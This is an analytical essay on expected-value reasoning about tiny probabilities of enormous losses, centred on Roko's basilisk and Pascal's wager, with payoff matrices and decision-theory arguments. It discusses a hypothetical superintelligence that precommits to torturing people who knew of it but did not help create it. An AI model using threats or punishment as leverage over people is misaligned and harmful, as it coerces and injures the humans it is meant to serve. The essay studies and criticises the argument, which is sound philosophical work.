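# Expected-value reasoning about speculative scenarios with very large negative payoffs

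## Credences, utilities and the basilisk argument

Expected-value reasoning is a method for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. A person using it lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it would be, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. The option with the highest total is the best. Insurers price policies in roughly this way, and many economists and philosophers treat some version of the method as the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty.

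Expected-value reasoning runs into difficulty with outcomes that are extremely bad and extremely unlikely. If the loss is large enough, it dominates the total however small its probability, so a person who trusts the arithmetic could end up giving away most of their income because of a scenario that will almost certainly never happen. A well-known case is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument about a future artificial intelligence (AI) that might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. Few people think the scenario is likely, but it is harder to say whether that is enough reason to ignore it. The answer depends on how the calculation combines the probability with the size of the loss.

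### Credence, evidence and utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.001 in a house fire this year thinks the fire is as likely as drawing the one marked ticket from a box of a thousand. People can also have credences about things for which there are no observed frequencies, such as the behaviour of machines that do not exist yet, but it is much less clear where those numbers should come from.

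The credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account is their prior. Bayes' rule gives the credence that should replace it afterwards. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

Suppose the prior for a fire is 0.001, and an electrician then finds faulty wiring in the house. An inspection would find such a fault in 20% of the houses that go on to burn and in 2% of the others. The new credence is $0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.01998)$, or about 0.0099, just under 1 in 100. It has risen roughly tenfold because the fault is ten times as common in houses that burn. If the fault were equally common in both groups, finding it would not have changed the credence. Similarly, hearing a frightening story should raise a person's credence only to the extent that people are more likely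 to tell the story if it is true.

A utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing. Utility differs from money, since losing 1,000 hurts a person with 2,000 in the bank far more than it hurts a millionaire. The zero point is a matter of convenience. If zero represents the current situation, a loss of size $L$ has a payoff of $-L$.

The expected value of an option $a$ is then the sum, over all the possible states of the world $s$, of utility times credence:

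$$EV(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

Many authors call this total the expected utility. The credence in the formula is the one that applies if the person takes option $a$. This hardly matters for fire insurance, because buying a policy barely changes the chance of a fire. It matters a good deal for an AI that people can help to build or refuse to build.

### A rare loss that causes no trouble

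A household that faces a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of a fire costing 200,000 has an expected monetary loss of 200. If an insurer offers full cover for a premium of 300, a household that buys the policy every year will be 100 a year worse off on average. Buying is still sensible because utility is not proportional to money.

Suppose the household owns 250,000 in total, house included, and its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth. This is a common modelling choice, under which each extra unit of money is worth a little less than the one before. Going without insurance lowers the household's expected utility by $0.001 \times \ln 5$, or about 0.0016, while paying the 300 premium lowers it by about 0.0012. The household should therefore buy the policy, and on these assumptions it could pay up to about 402 and still benefit. A household with 2 million should pay no more than about 211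 for the same cover, so it should decline. The insurer collects 300,000 from a thousand policyholders and pays out 200,000 in an average year.

A small chance of a large sum does not always justify action. The LessWrong post *Politics as Charity* gives the example of Jane, a voter who stands to lose 20,000 dollars if a ballot measure passes. Jane puts her chance of casting the deciding vote at 1 in 1,000,000, so the expected benefit of voting is two cents. An hour of her time is worth far more than that, so voting does not make financial sense for her.

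In both examples, a different credence could change the decision. If the chance of a fire were 1 in 2,000, the most the first household should pay would drop to about 201, so a premium of 300 would be too high. Speculative scenarios also tend to lack two advantages of the fire example: insurers have counted many fires, and a fire cannot destroy more than the household owns.

### Three kinds of very large loss

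Suppose a precaution reduces utility by $c$ and removes a chance $p$ of losing $L$ units of utility. The precaution is worth taking when $pL > c$, or equivalently when $L > c/p$. If $c$ is 1, the loss has to be greater than a million at a credence of one in a million, and greater than a trillion at one in a trillion. Whether the precaution is still worth taking at very small credences therefore depends on how large $L$ can get, and people who discuss these cases often conflate three possibilities that have quite different consequences.

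The mildest case is a single very large but finite loss, which has the same structure as an ordinary insurance problem. If $L$ is a billion and the precaution lowers utility by 1, the precaution is worth taking exactly when the credence in the loss is above one in a billion. Two people who disagree about the precaution can therefore argue about the probability, and evidence could in principle settle the matter.

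Losses can also be finite but unbounded, meaning that for any loss there is a worse possible one. A low credence then gives no lasting protection, because a larger threat can offset it. At a probability of one in a trillion, a threatened loss of a thousand trillion units still gives an expected loss of 1,000. The expected loss stays bounded only if the credence shrinks fast enough as the threatened loss grows. If the credence in a threat of size $L$ is never more than $1/L$, the expected loss never rises above 1. If the credence falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, the expected loss is $\sqrt{L}$, which is a million for a threat of a trillion and more for every larger threat. Whether reasonable credences fall fast enough is one of the main points in dispute.

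If a payoff is minus infinity, a credence of one half and a credence of one in a trillion trillion give the same expected value, because any positive number times minus infinity is minus infinity. The utility lost by taking the precaution makes no difference either, provided it is finite. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should believe in God because an infinite payoff is at stake, works the same way. A credence of exactly 0 would avoid the problem, but it is an extreme position, because under Bayes' rule a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

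In conversation, people often say "infinitely bad" when they mean "very, very bad", and this confusion leads to replies that address the wrong claim. Pointing out that a scenario is extremely improbable is a good answer if the loss is a fixed billion, but not if it is infinite. Objections to the arithmetic of infinity don't address threats of finite loss.

### What Roko argued

Roko, a regular contributor to the community blog LessWrong, posted the argument there on 23 July 2010. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the blog, which covers reasoning and AI, a year earlier. The day before, in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), Roko had complained that people who give heavily to the most efficient charities suffer for it in their private lives. Friends find them weird, potential partners stay away, and the billions of strangers who each benefit slightly do nothing in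 return. In the next day's post, Roko looked for ways to lighten this burden and also described a much heavier one.

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Humanity succeeds in building a superintelligent AI that means well. The design Roko had in mind was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would pursue what humanity would want after fuller reflection.
2. Such an AI would have reason to want an earlier start. *Roko's basilisk*, the article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, spells out the thought: more than 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could have saved them.
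3. Donations towards reducing existential risks, such as human extinction, make it more likely that this AI comes into being.
4. The AI cannot change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If donors expect it to punish those who give too little, they have a motive to give more. So the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to a course of action, including one that may be pointless by the time it falls due.
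5. People who never knew about the risks are safe. According to LessWrong's own reference page on the affair, Roko thought the AI would particularly target those who had thought about this very argument, because they would be better able to model its reasoning. On that view, reading the post puts the reader in more danger.

Roko imagined a future of plenty for people who had ignored existential risk and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. The post also described a cheap way for donors to avoid this punishment. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away any winnings. Under the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, some version of the donor would win and pay, and Roko suggested that this would satisfy the AI.

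The argument depends most on step 4, which raises the decision-theoretic question of whether an AI would have any reason to carry out the punishment once it existed. Even a reader who grants all five steps does not have to conclude that people should give in to the threat, and Roko did not. Bensinger (2015) points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that Roko meant the argument as an objection to designing an AI around coherent extrapolated volition. If that design would lead an AI to torture people, nobody should build it. Roko wrote in the comments that the proposal should be replaced with something that could not use "negative incentives" on people trying to reduce existential risk.

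The version that spread afterwards, which is what "the basilisk argument" now usually means, has the same steps but the opposite conclusion, that one should help create the AI because it might punish those who knew of it and did not help. Bensinger traces the change to a confusion between asserting "if P, then Q" and arguing "P, therefore Q", and notes that sites describing the argument as a fundraising pitch never cite anyone who used it as one. Both conclusions are ways to reduce the same expected loss. A donor hopes to escape punishment if the AI arrives, whereas Roko wanted to make its arrival less likely. These aims conflict because, on Roko's premises, each donation makes the AI more likely.

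Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments, deleted the post and the whole discussion within hours, and banned the subject from the site. The ban was no longer in force when Bensinger wrote in 2015. Yudkowsky later said he had never believed Roko's version, but had worried that some unknown variant of it might work. Both Bensinger and LessWrong's reference page say that most commenters rejected the argument at the time, but Bensinger seems to have written that page too, so the two accounts are roughly one source. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, however, mentions commenters who believed that reading the post had put them in danger, and one reader replied to Bensinger that plenty of users had found something along these lines plausible, even if almost nobody accepted the argument as written. A later LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, is better evidence of where opinion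 settled, because it defends the threat yet concedes at the start that there is an apparent consensus that this kind of extortion does not work on people.

Roko's own probabilities were not tiny. *Roko's Basilisk* (Felton, 2025) quotes a later comment in which Roko regrets encountering these ideas and puts the probability of the harm at "more like 1/500 type numbers". At 1 in 500, a possible loss of 200,000 amounts to an expected loss of 400, the kind of risk people ordinarily insure against. Commenters under Bensinger's post recall a line in which Roko considers a reader who thinks the probability is only 1%, but they disagree about whether that figure refers to the punishment or to the soundness of the argument. On the second reading, the probability of punishment is lower, because the 1% still has to be multiplied by the credence that anyone builds such an AI.

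Many retellings omit these figures and rely on the size of the loss. In one that Bensinger quotes, Roko urges everyone to appease an AI that may never exist, "simply because the consequences of defying it would be so great". The loss has also grown. Roko's "living hell" had no stated duration, and on a natural reading it is a huge but finite harm. The philosopher Isabel Millar, whom Felton quotes, describes an AI that recreates its victim in simulation "to torture for all eternity". If every day of that torture counts equally, the payoff is minus infinity, and lowering Roko's probability from 1 in 500 to one in a trillion would not change the result.

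## The basilisk payoff matrix, cell by cell

The popular version of the basilisk argument can be written as a table of six numbers. The table below appeared in an earlier version of an online encyclopedia's article on the subject.

| | AI is never built | AI is built |
|---|---|---|
| Not aware of the AI | 0 | 1 |
| Aware, does not contribute | 0 | −∞ |
| Aware, contributes | −1 | 1 |

Each number is one person's utility, and zero is the utility of a life in which the AI never arrives and the person gives nothing towards it. The table is useful because almost every disputable part of the argument is either one of these numbers or something the table leaves out.

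### Where the six numbers come from

If nobody ever builds the AI, people who gave nothing are at 0, whether or not they had heard of it. People who contributed are at −1 because of what they gave up. That loss is the unit for every other payoff in the table. In Roko's post, the sacrifice is all of a donor's disposable income, so one unit is already a large loss.

If the AI does arrive, people who never knew about it get 1. They enjoy the benefits of a well-meaning superintelligence, which has no reason to punish them because the threat could never have influenced them. Contributors also get 1. They receive nothing extra, which fits Roko's post. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* notes that the post offered no reward beyond escaping the punishment. Oddly, the contributor's sacrifice lowers the payoff by 1 only if the AI never arrives.

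The remaining payoff, for the person who knew and did not contribute, is minus infinity. This assumes that the punishment is infinitely bad and happens to the person making the choice. In many retellings, the AI arrives long after that person has died and tortures a simulated copy. Tom Chivers explains the reasoning in *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in a passage quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026): a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, so making one amounts to bringing you back to life. RationalWiki replies that the whole premise becomes meaningless for anyone who rejects this view of identity, because they would not feel the copy's pain. I think that conclusion is too quick, since people often care about suffering they don't feel.

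A smaller loss would then remain in that cell. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a blog post, avoids the problem of copies. In its scenario, an AI in 2040 searches historical records to find out who supported its creation, and many of those people would still be alive.

"Aware" can mean knowing about existential risks, which was Roko's criterion, or knowing about the AI and its threat, as in the version that spread. By Roko's criterion, someone who has read one newspaper article about the dangers of AI may no longer belong in the top row, even if they have never heard of the basilisk.

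### What each row is worth

Let $p$ be the credence that someone builds the AI, and suppose for now that it stays the same whatever the person does. The expected values are:

$$EV(\text{unaware}) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot 1 = p$$

$$EV(\text{contribute}) = (1-p)\cdot(-1) + p\cdot 1 = 2p - 1$$

$$EV(\text{abstain}) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot(-\infty) = -\infty \quad \text{for every } p > 0$$

An aware person can only contribute or abstain. Neither option dominates the other, meaning that neither is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. Abstaining is better if the AI never arrives (0 against −1), while contributing is better if it does (1 against minus infinity). A person therefore needs the probabilities, or some other rule, to choose.

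However, because the loss is infinite, any credence above zero gives the same recommendation. Contributing would still have the higher expected value if five of the six numbers took almost any finite values.

### The threshold for a finite loss

Roko's "living hell" was apparently finite, and so is the punishment in Chivers's version, where the AI tortures the copy "for billions of subjective years". So it makes sense to replace minus infinity with $-L$ and see how large $L$ has to be.

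Abstaining is now worth $-pL$. Contributing is better when

$$2p - 1 > -pL, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad L > \frac{1}{p} - 2.$$

At $p = 1/500$, the order of magnitude Roko gave in a later comment, $L$ has to exceed 498 for contributing to have the higher expected value. Contributing has an expected value of −0.996, and abstaining has the same value when $L$ is exactly 498. If $p$ is one in a million, $L$ has to exceed 999,998.

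These are multiples of the cost of contributing. Suppose someone considers a day of torture exactly as bad as giving up all their disposable income. At 1 in 500, they should contribute if the AI threatens them with more than 498 days of torture, or about 16 months. At one in a million, the threat would have to be more than 2,700 years. Chivers's threat is far above both thresholds. Even one billion years of torture is about 365 billion days, so contributing would be the better option at any credence above roughly 1 in 365 billion.

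That threshold is very low, but a probability can still fall below it. RationalWiki suggests treating the chance of this particular AI as negligible once the odds against it exceed 10<sup>30</sup> to 1. At those odds, a billion years of torture adds less than a billionth of a billionth of a unit to the expected loss, and nobody should give up their income to avoid it. Improbability is therefore a reasonable reply to Roko and Chivers, though not to the matrix as printed.

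The threshold also gives an odd result when the AI is likely. At $p = 1/2$ it is 0, so any punishment makes contributing the better option. Above one half it is negative, so contributing is better even if the AI leaves non-contributors no worse off. This happens because abstainers also miss the +1 that contributors get when the AI arrives, which makes the difference between contributing and abstaining in that column $L + 1$ rather than $L$.

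### An AI that arrives and punishes nobody

The matrix has a single column for a world with the AI, and everyone who knew about the AI and did not contribute suffers in that column. This treats building the AI and being punished by it as the same event, but someone could build a superintelligence that has no interest in who contributed.

This creates a problem for anyone putting a number on $p$. Roko's figure of 1 in 500 most naturally means the chance of suffering the harm. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Let me introduce Orphan's Basilisk* instead took it as the chance that the basilisk would be the AI people created. The two probabilities are equal only if a basilisk, once built, is certain to punish. Neither is the chance that people build a superintelligent AI of any kind, which could be far higher.

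Some people on LessWrong thought the chance was far higher. In *Best career models for doing research?*, a December 2010 discussion, one commenter put the chance of humanity finishing a friendly-AI project within a hundred years at about 10%. "Friendly AI" was the site's term for a superintelligence that reliably preserves human values, roughly the kind Roko had in mind.

The matrix needs a third column to separate the AI being built from the AI punishing people. Let $r$ be the credence that someone builds the AI, and $q$ the credence that someone builds it and it punishes those who knew and did not help. The version below also subtracts a constant $c$ from contributors' payoffs whether or not anyone builds the AI.

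| | AI is never built | AI is built, punishes nobody | AI is built and punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | $1-r$ | $r-q$ | $q$ |
| Not aware | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Aware, does not contribute | 0 | 1 | $-L$ |
| Aware, contributes | $-c$ | $1-c$ | $1-c$ |

The expected values become:

$$EV(\text{unaware}) = r$$

$$EV(\text{contribute}) = r - c$$

$$EV(\text{abstain}) = (r-q) - qL = r - q(1+L)$$

Contributing is better when $q(1+L) > c$, or when $L > c/q - 1$. The overall chance that someone builds the AI, $r$, cancels out, so it affects everyone's expected payoff but not whether to contribute. If the AI arrives and punishes nobody, contributing leaves the person worse off by $c$, just as it would if the AI had never arrived.

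The extra column can reverse the recommendation. Take $r = 1/10$, $q = 1/500$, $c = 1$ and a punishment of $L = 100$. Someone using the original matrix might reasonably enter 1/10 as the chance that the AI is built. Contributing would then be worth −0.8 and abstaining −10, so contributing is better. With the columns separated, contributing is worth −0.9 and abstaining about −0.10, so abstaining is better. Contributing becomes the better choice when $L$ exceeds 8 in the original matrix, but only when it exceeds 499 in the split version.

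With an infinite loss, splitting the columns would make no difference.

### What a contribution costs and what it buys

Subtracting $c$ from the contributor's payoff in every column is a much smaller correction. With $c = 1$ and the same credence used in each formula, it raises the threshold by exactly one unit.

| Credence that the AI is built and punishes | Original matrix: contribute if $L$ exceeds | Constant cost of 1: contribute if $L$ exceeds |
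|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 500 | 498 | 499 |
| 1 in a million | 999,998 | 999,999 |

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* also uses a constant cost, and its formula shows what the original matrix assumes. In that model, a person can cooperate at a cost of $c$ or defect at no cost. If the basilisk comes into existence, cooperators get a reward $R$, which may just be safety, and defectors suffer a punishment $P$. Cooperating has an expected value of $p(R-c) + (1-p)(-c)$, which simplifies to $pR - c$. Defecting has an expected value of $-pP$. It is therefore better to cooperate when

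$$p(R+P) > c.$$

Setting $R = 1$ and $P = L$ gives the same condition as the split matrix, with the blog's $p$ in the role of $q$. The original matrix, with its threshold of $1/p - 2$, requires $R = 2$ and $c = 1$, so it describes an AI that refunds its donors. Nothing in Roko's post suggests a refund, though someone might think that money lost before an age of plenty would hardly matter once that age arrived.

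The blog post concludes that cooperating may be rational if the basilisk's probability is "non-trivial" and the punishment is severe. But by its own inequality, a large enough punishment makes up for even a trivial probability.

Changing the cost has a much larger effect, since the threshold is roughly proportional to $c$. Roko's lottery-ticket scheme relies on this. If a ticket costs a ten-thousandth of a unit and the AI would accept it as a full contribution, then at a probability of 1 in 500 the ticket is worth buying whenever punishment would leave the person more than a twentieth of a unit worse off. According to RationalWiki, someone asked Roko in the comments whether he was really doing all this, and he answered "sure". The scheme is weakest in assuming that the AI would accept the ticket.

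The same doubt applies to larger gifts. In both matrices, contributing brings complete safety. But if the AI demands all of a donor's disposable income, a person who gives half loses that money and may still face the full punishment, which is worse than giving nothing, whatever happens. If the AI instead punishes the less generous half of donors, half would still be punished even if everyone doubled their donations. Roko added that donors who gave more to avoid punishment would make the AI more likely to want to punish them.

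Suppose, then, that contributing lowers the chance of punishment from $q$ to $q'$ without removing it. The condition becomes

$$(q - q')(1+L) > c.$$

If a donation cuts the chance of punishment from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, the threshold at a cost of 1 rises from 499 to 999. If it does not lower the chance at all, no finite punishment is large enough to justify donating. An AI that punished its helpers would make the left-hand side negative.

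The remaining assumption is that any AI counts as +1 for everyone it doesn't punish. But according to RationalWiki, a future in which a superintelligence hands out cruel punishments is not much to look forward to, even for those it spares. If life under such an AI is worth $g$ instead of 1, the threshold becomes $c/q - g$. With $q = 1/500$ and $c = 1$, lowering $g$ from 1 to −100 raises the threshold from 499 to 600. Halving $q$ instead raises it to 999. An AI that was equally terrible for everybody, including contributors, would not affect the choice as long as donations did not change how likely it was to arrive.

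The matrix counts only one person's utility. The 2025 blog post points out that the argument requires people to be "remarkably selfish", because they would be helping to create something dreadful for others to protect themselves. This is a problem for the argument because Roko was writing for people who gave their money away. An altruist who counted other people's punishments would want to know how much each donation raised the number of victims, which the matrix doesn't include.

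### The price of knowing

The top row of the matrix is the best one to be in. Someone who is unaware of the AI does at least as well in each column as someone who is aware, whatever the aware person does. In the original matrix, the unaware person can expect $p$, while a contributor can expect $2p - 1$, which is lower by $1 - p$. If the loss is finite, someone who abstains can expect $-pL$, which is lower than $p$ by $p(1+L)$. An aware person who chooses well therefore loses the smaller of these two amounts:

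$$\text{loss from awareness} = \min\{\,1-p,\; p(1+L)\,\}$$

For example, at $p = 1/500$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the best option is to contribute, and knowing about the AI leaves the person 0.998 units worse off. At $L = 100$, the best option is to abstain, and the loss is 0.202 units. In the split matrix, the loss is the smaller of $c$ and $q(1+L)$. Awareness never has a positive value in either version.

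This is unusual. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option. The reason is simple. Whatever a person learns, they can still do what they would have done without learning it. They will change their plan only when the new information makes another option look better, so on average they can only gain. If $e$ stands for the possible findings and $a$ for the options,

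$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EV(a \mid e) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EV(a \mid e).$$

The left side is the expected value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing without looking.

In the insurance example, suppose the insurer charges 500 for full cover. That is more than the 402 the household should be willing to pay, so it goes without. It then gets a free electrical inspection. There is about a 2% chance that the electrician finds faulty wiring, which would raise the credence in a fire to just under 1 in 100 and make the policy well worth buying. Otherwise the household stays uninsured. With logarithmic utility, the inspection is worth about 70 in money, even though it usually won't change the household's decision.

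This works only if the insurer's price stays the same. If the insurer raised premiums for every inspected household, whatever the result, a household that had been happy to buy cover could end up worse off because of the inspection. The information would no longer be free in the sense that Good's theorem requires, because getting it would change the payoffs.

The same assumption fails in the basilisk matrix. If the AI arrives, an unaware person who gives nothing gets 1, while an aware person who gives nothing gets $-L$. Good's proof assumes that people can recover the old payoff by ignoring what they learned, but the aware person can't. Learning the argument therefore moves a reader to a worse row even if it doesn't change their credence in the AI.

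Someone who sells a car with faulty brakes, for example, may be in much more trouble if they knew about the fault. But a court can examine what the seller knew, and the law already sets out the consequences. In the basilisk matrix, it is only an assumption that a future AI would find out who knew and treat them differently. If the AI would treat people the same whether or not they knew, the difference between the rows disappears and Good's theorem applies again.

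LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* page defines a basilisk as any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it. The matrix makes this definition precise and shows why such information is hard to discuss in public, since nobody can weigh up the top row and then decide to stay there. One participant in the December 2010 discussion made this point about the ban, arguing that once you understand why an idea is dangerous, you already know it and can no longer choose whether to learn it. Another commenter there argued that releasing the censored knowledge had strongly negative expected value from an altruist's perspective. On the matrix's assumptions, this would be right for the readers themselves, although the size of the loss depends on how they respond. At $q = 1/500$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, each reader who contributes loses 1 unit, and each reader who ignores the threat loses about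 2.

The matrix leaves out the worry that the basilisk causes some readers. RationalWiki reports a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community in which 331 of 1,606 respondents said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though 189 of those 331 added that they worry about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the proportion may not be typical. This anxiety is the only harm from awareness for which there is any direct evidence, and it occurs whether or not anyone ever builds the AI. For those readers, the 0 in the "aware, does not contribute" row should be slightly negative.

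The matrix leaves out the main reason someone might want to know about the basilisk. Its only options for an aware person are to contribute or do nothing. Roko concluded that people should not build an AI of this design, and acting on that conclusion requires a third option, which is working to prevent it. With $p$ held fixed, this option looks pointless, since the person makes a sacrifice and faces the same punishment. It makes sense only if people can change the probability that such an AI is built, and in that case the benefit of knowing about the danger could outweigh the harm.

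## When the payoff is minus infinity

Like Pascal's wager, the basilisk matrix depends on a single infinite entry. Philosophers have argued about the wager for more than three centuries, and most of their work on infinite payoffs concerns rewards. Some of it applies directly to an infinite punishment, but the best-known objection to the wager works rather differently when the infinity is negative.

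### Pascal's matrix

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician who died in 1662, left the argument among notes for an unfinished book, the *Pensées*. He thought reason could not settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to live either as if God exists or as if he doesn't, and so should consider what they stand to gain and lose. The philosopher Alan Hájek reconstructs the argument in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) with the following payoffs, where $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ can be any finite numbers.

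| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | $f_1$ |
| Wager against God | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |

To wager for God is to take up a way of life that fosters belief, and to keep to it until death. Let $p$ be the credence that God exists. The expected values are:

$$EV(\text{for}) = p\cdot\infty + (1-p)f_1 = \infty$$

$$EV(\text{against}) = p f_2 + (1-p) f_3, \text{ which is finite}$$

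If rationality requires people to have a positive credence in God and to maximise expected value, it seems to follow that they should wager for God, however small their credence.

In this version, the unbeliever only misses out on heaven. Pascal also mentions "misery", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes a dispute over how bad he meant it to be. Some commentators read it as damnation and set $f_2$ to minus infinity. Others keep $f_2$ finite, because Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect.

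The version with infinite misery is closer to the basilisk. If $f_2$ is minus infinity, heaven is worth 1, and wagering for a God who does not exist loses 1, Pascal's matrix becomes the two "aware" rows of the basilisk matrix. The objection that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands also applies to the basilisk, since there are many possible AIs.

### Arithmetic with infinities

*Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) sets out the usual rules for plus and minus infinity. Adding a finite number to an infinity, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves it unchanged. Multiplying it by 0 gives 0. This is why the size of the credence made no difference in the basilisk matrix.

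The rules give no value for infinity minus infinity, and they could not do so consistently. Suppose it had some finite value $x$. Since $\infty + 1 = \infty$, the sum $1 + \infty - \infty$ would have to equal both $x$ and $x + 1$.

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) describes a coin that brings an infinite good if it lands heads and an infinite evil if it lands tails. A coin with a 90% chance of heads is obviously better than one with a 10% chance, but neither has an expected value, so expected-value reasoning cannot rank them. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) lists this among the standard problems for expected-value reasoning, which makes an option with some chance of each infinity incomparable with every other option.

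This affects some retellings of the basilisk. If endless torture is infinitely bad because every day counts equally, then an endless happy life under a benevolent AI should be infinitely good. If plus infinity replaces each 1 in the split matrix, contributing is worth plus infinity and abstaining is worth $(r-q)\cdot\infty + q\cdot(-\infty)$, where $r$ is the credence that someone builds the AI and $q$ the credence that it also punishes people who didn't help. That sum is undefined, so the calculation no longer shows that abstaining is worse. The popular argument avoids this only by treating endless torture as infinitely bad while valuing paradise the same as one person's disposable income.

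### Mixed strategies

Hájek's main objection relies only on the infinite reward. Suppose someone uses a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice between options to chance. They toss a fair coin and wager for God if it lands heads, and against God if it lands tails. Half of infinity is infinity, so this strategy has the same expected value as wagering for God outright.

The coin can be as biased as one likes. Hájek suggests wagering for God only if a die lands on 6, or only if a meteor tunnels through a mountain. Even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer also has infinite expected value. Pascal's premises therefore don't imply that anyone should wager for God, because every other course of action has the same expected value. Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made the basic point in the 1980s, and *Mixed Strategies Can't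 Evade Pascal's Wager* quotes Duff's suggestion that it amounts to "a reductio ad absurdum of the Wager".

That article, by Bradley Monton, also offers a reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. If the coin lands tails, the person is back where they started, and whatever made tossing it reasonable the first time makes it reasonable again. Someone who keeps tossing will almost certainly end up wagering for God. Robertson answered that this depends on the odds. Someone could roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on, wagering for God only if a 1 comes up. The chance of ever rolling a 1 is only one half.

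With an infinite loss, the ties are at the bottom of the scale. Take someone who draws one of a thousand tickets and contributes unless they draw the single ticket marked "abstain". In the original basilisk matrix, with $p$ as the credence that someone builds the AI, this plan is worth

$$0.999\,(2p-1) + 0.001\cdot p\cdot(-\infty) = -\infty.$$

So contributing with probability 0.999 is no better than abstaining. Contributing for certain is still worth $2p-1$, which is finite and therefore better than both. This means the coin toss defeats Pascal's wager but not the basilisk argument. In the wager, a one-in-a-million chance of wagering for God is worth as much as doing so for certain. Roko's lottery-ticket scheme would likewise be an excellent plan if the AI offered an infinite reward, but against an infinite punishment it is worth no more than doing nothing, unless the AI is certain to accept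 the ticket itself as a full contribution.

That certainty is the weak point. Suppose there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the AI will judge a person's contribution too small and punish them anyway. Contributing is then worth

$$(1-p)(-1) + p(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 + p\,\varepsilon\cdot(-\infty) = -\infty$$

for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. Nobody could be sure exactly how much the AI would demand. Contributing, abstaining and campaigning against the AI all score minus infinity, so expected value gives no reason to prefer any of them. A defender could stipulate that contributors are perfectly safe. But the argument gets started by pointing out that nobody can be certain the AI will never exist, and the same modesty should apply to claims about whom it would spare.

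The trouble also spreads to unrelated decisions. Hájek calls this "Pascal's Revenge". Anyone who gives even a tiny credence to Pascal's description of their situation has infinities in all their calculations. For the household in the insurance example, which had good reason to pay 300 for cover, buying the policy and going without it would both have an expected value of minus infinity, because a basilisk might punish its members either way. Since practical reasoning plainly isn't useless, Hájek concludes that either decision theory or this way of representing infinite utility must change.

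### The continuity axiom

The conflict goes back to the reasons for maximising expected value at all. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, there is a way of assigning utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One of these axioms is continuity:

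> If $A$ is worse than $B$ and $B$ is worse than $C$, then there is some probability $p$, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the person is indifferent between getting $B$ for certain and a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson explain the axiom with a dial that controls the probability. As the dial turns slowly from one end to the other, the gamble must at some point become exactly as good as $B$.

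For the basilisk, let $A$ be the punishment, $B$ the loss of all disposable income (−1) and $C$ the status quo (0). If the punishment is a finite loss of $L$, a gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as bad as $B$ when the probability of punishment is $1/L$. With $L = 1{,}000$, that is a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the punishment is infinite, the gamble is worth minus infinity at any probability above zero and 0 at zero, so no probability gives it the value of −1 that the axiom requires.

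Bartha shows that infinite payoffs also violate two other axioms. One requires that raising the chance of the better outcome always makes a gamble better. But by the arithmetic above, cutting the risk of endless torture from 90% to 10% doesn't improve the gamble.

So the basilisk argument relies on a rule while violating the assumptions that normally justify it. Another possible justification, which Tarsney distinguishes from the axiomatic defence, takes the sizes of payoffs as given and appeals to the long run. Someone who maximises expected value over many independent choices will almost certainly do better overall. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out that the strong law of large numbers, which usually supports this defence, assumes a finite expected value. The defence also relies on repeated choices, and people would face the basilisk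 only once.

It is less clear whether the axiom or the payoff is at fault. Jeffrey and Edward McClennen found the idea of infinite utility suspect. People may be able to appreciate an infinite reward only to a finite degree, and perhaps the same is true of suffering. Even an endless punishment has a finite total if the person discounts the future. Someone who counts each day of torture as a loss of 1 unit, but discounts at 1% a year, faces a total loss of about 36,500 units.

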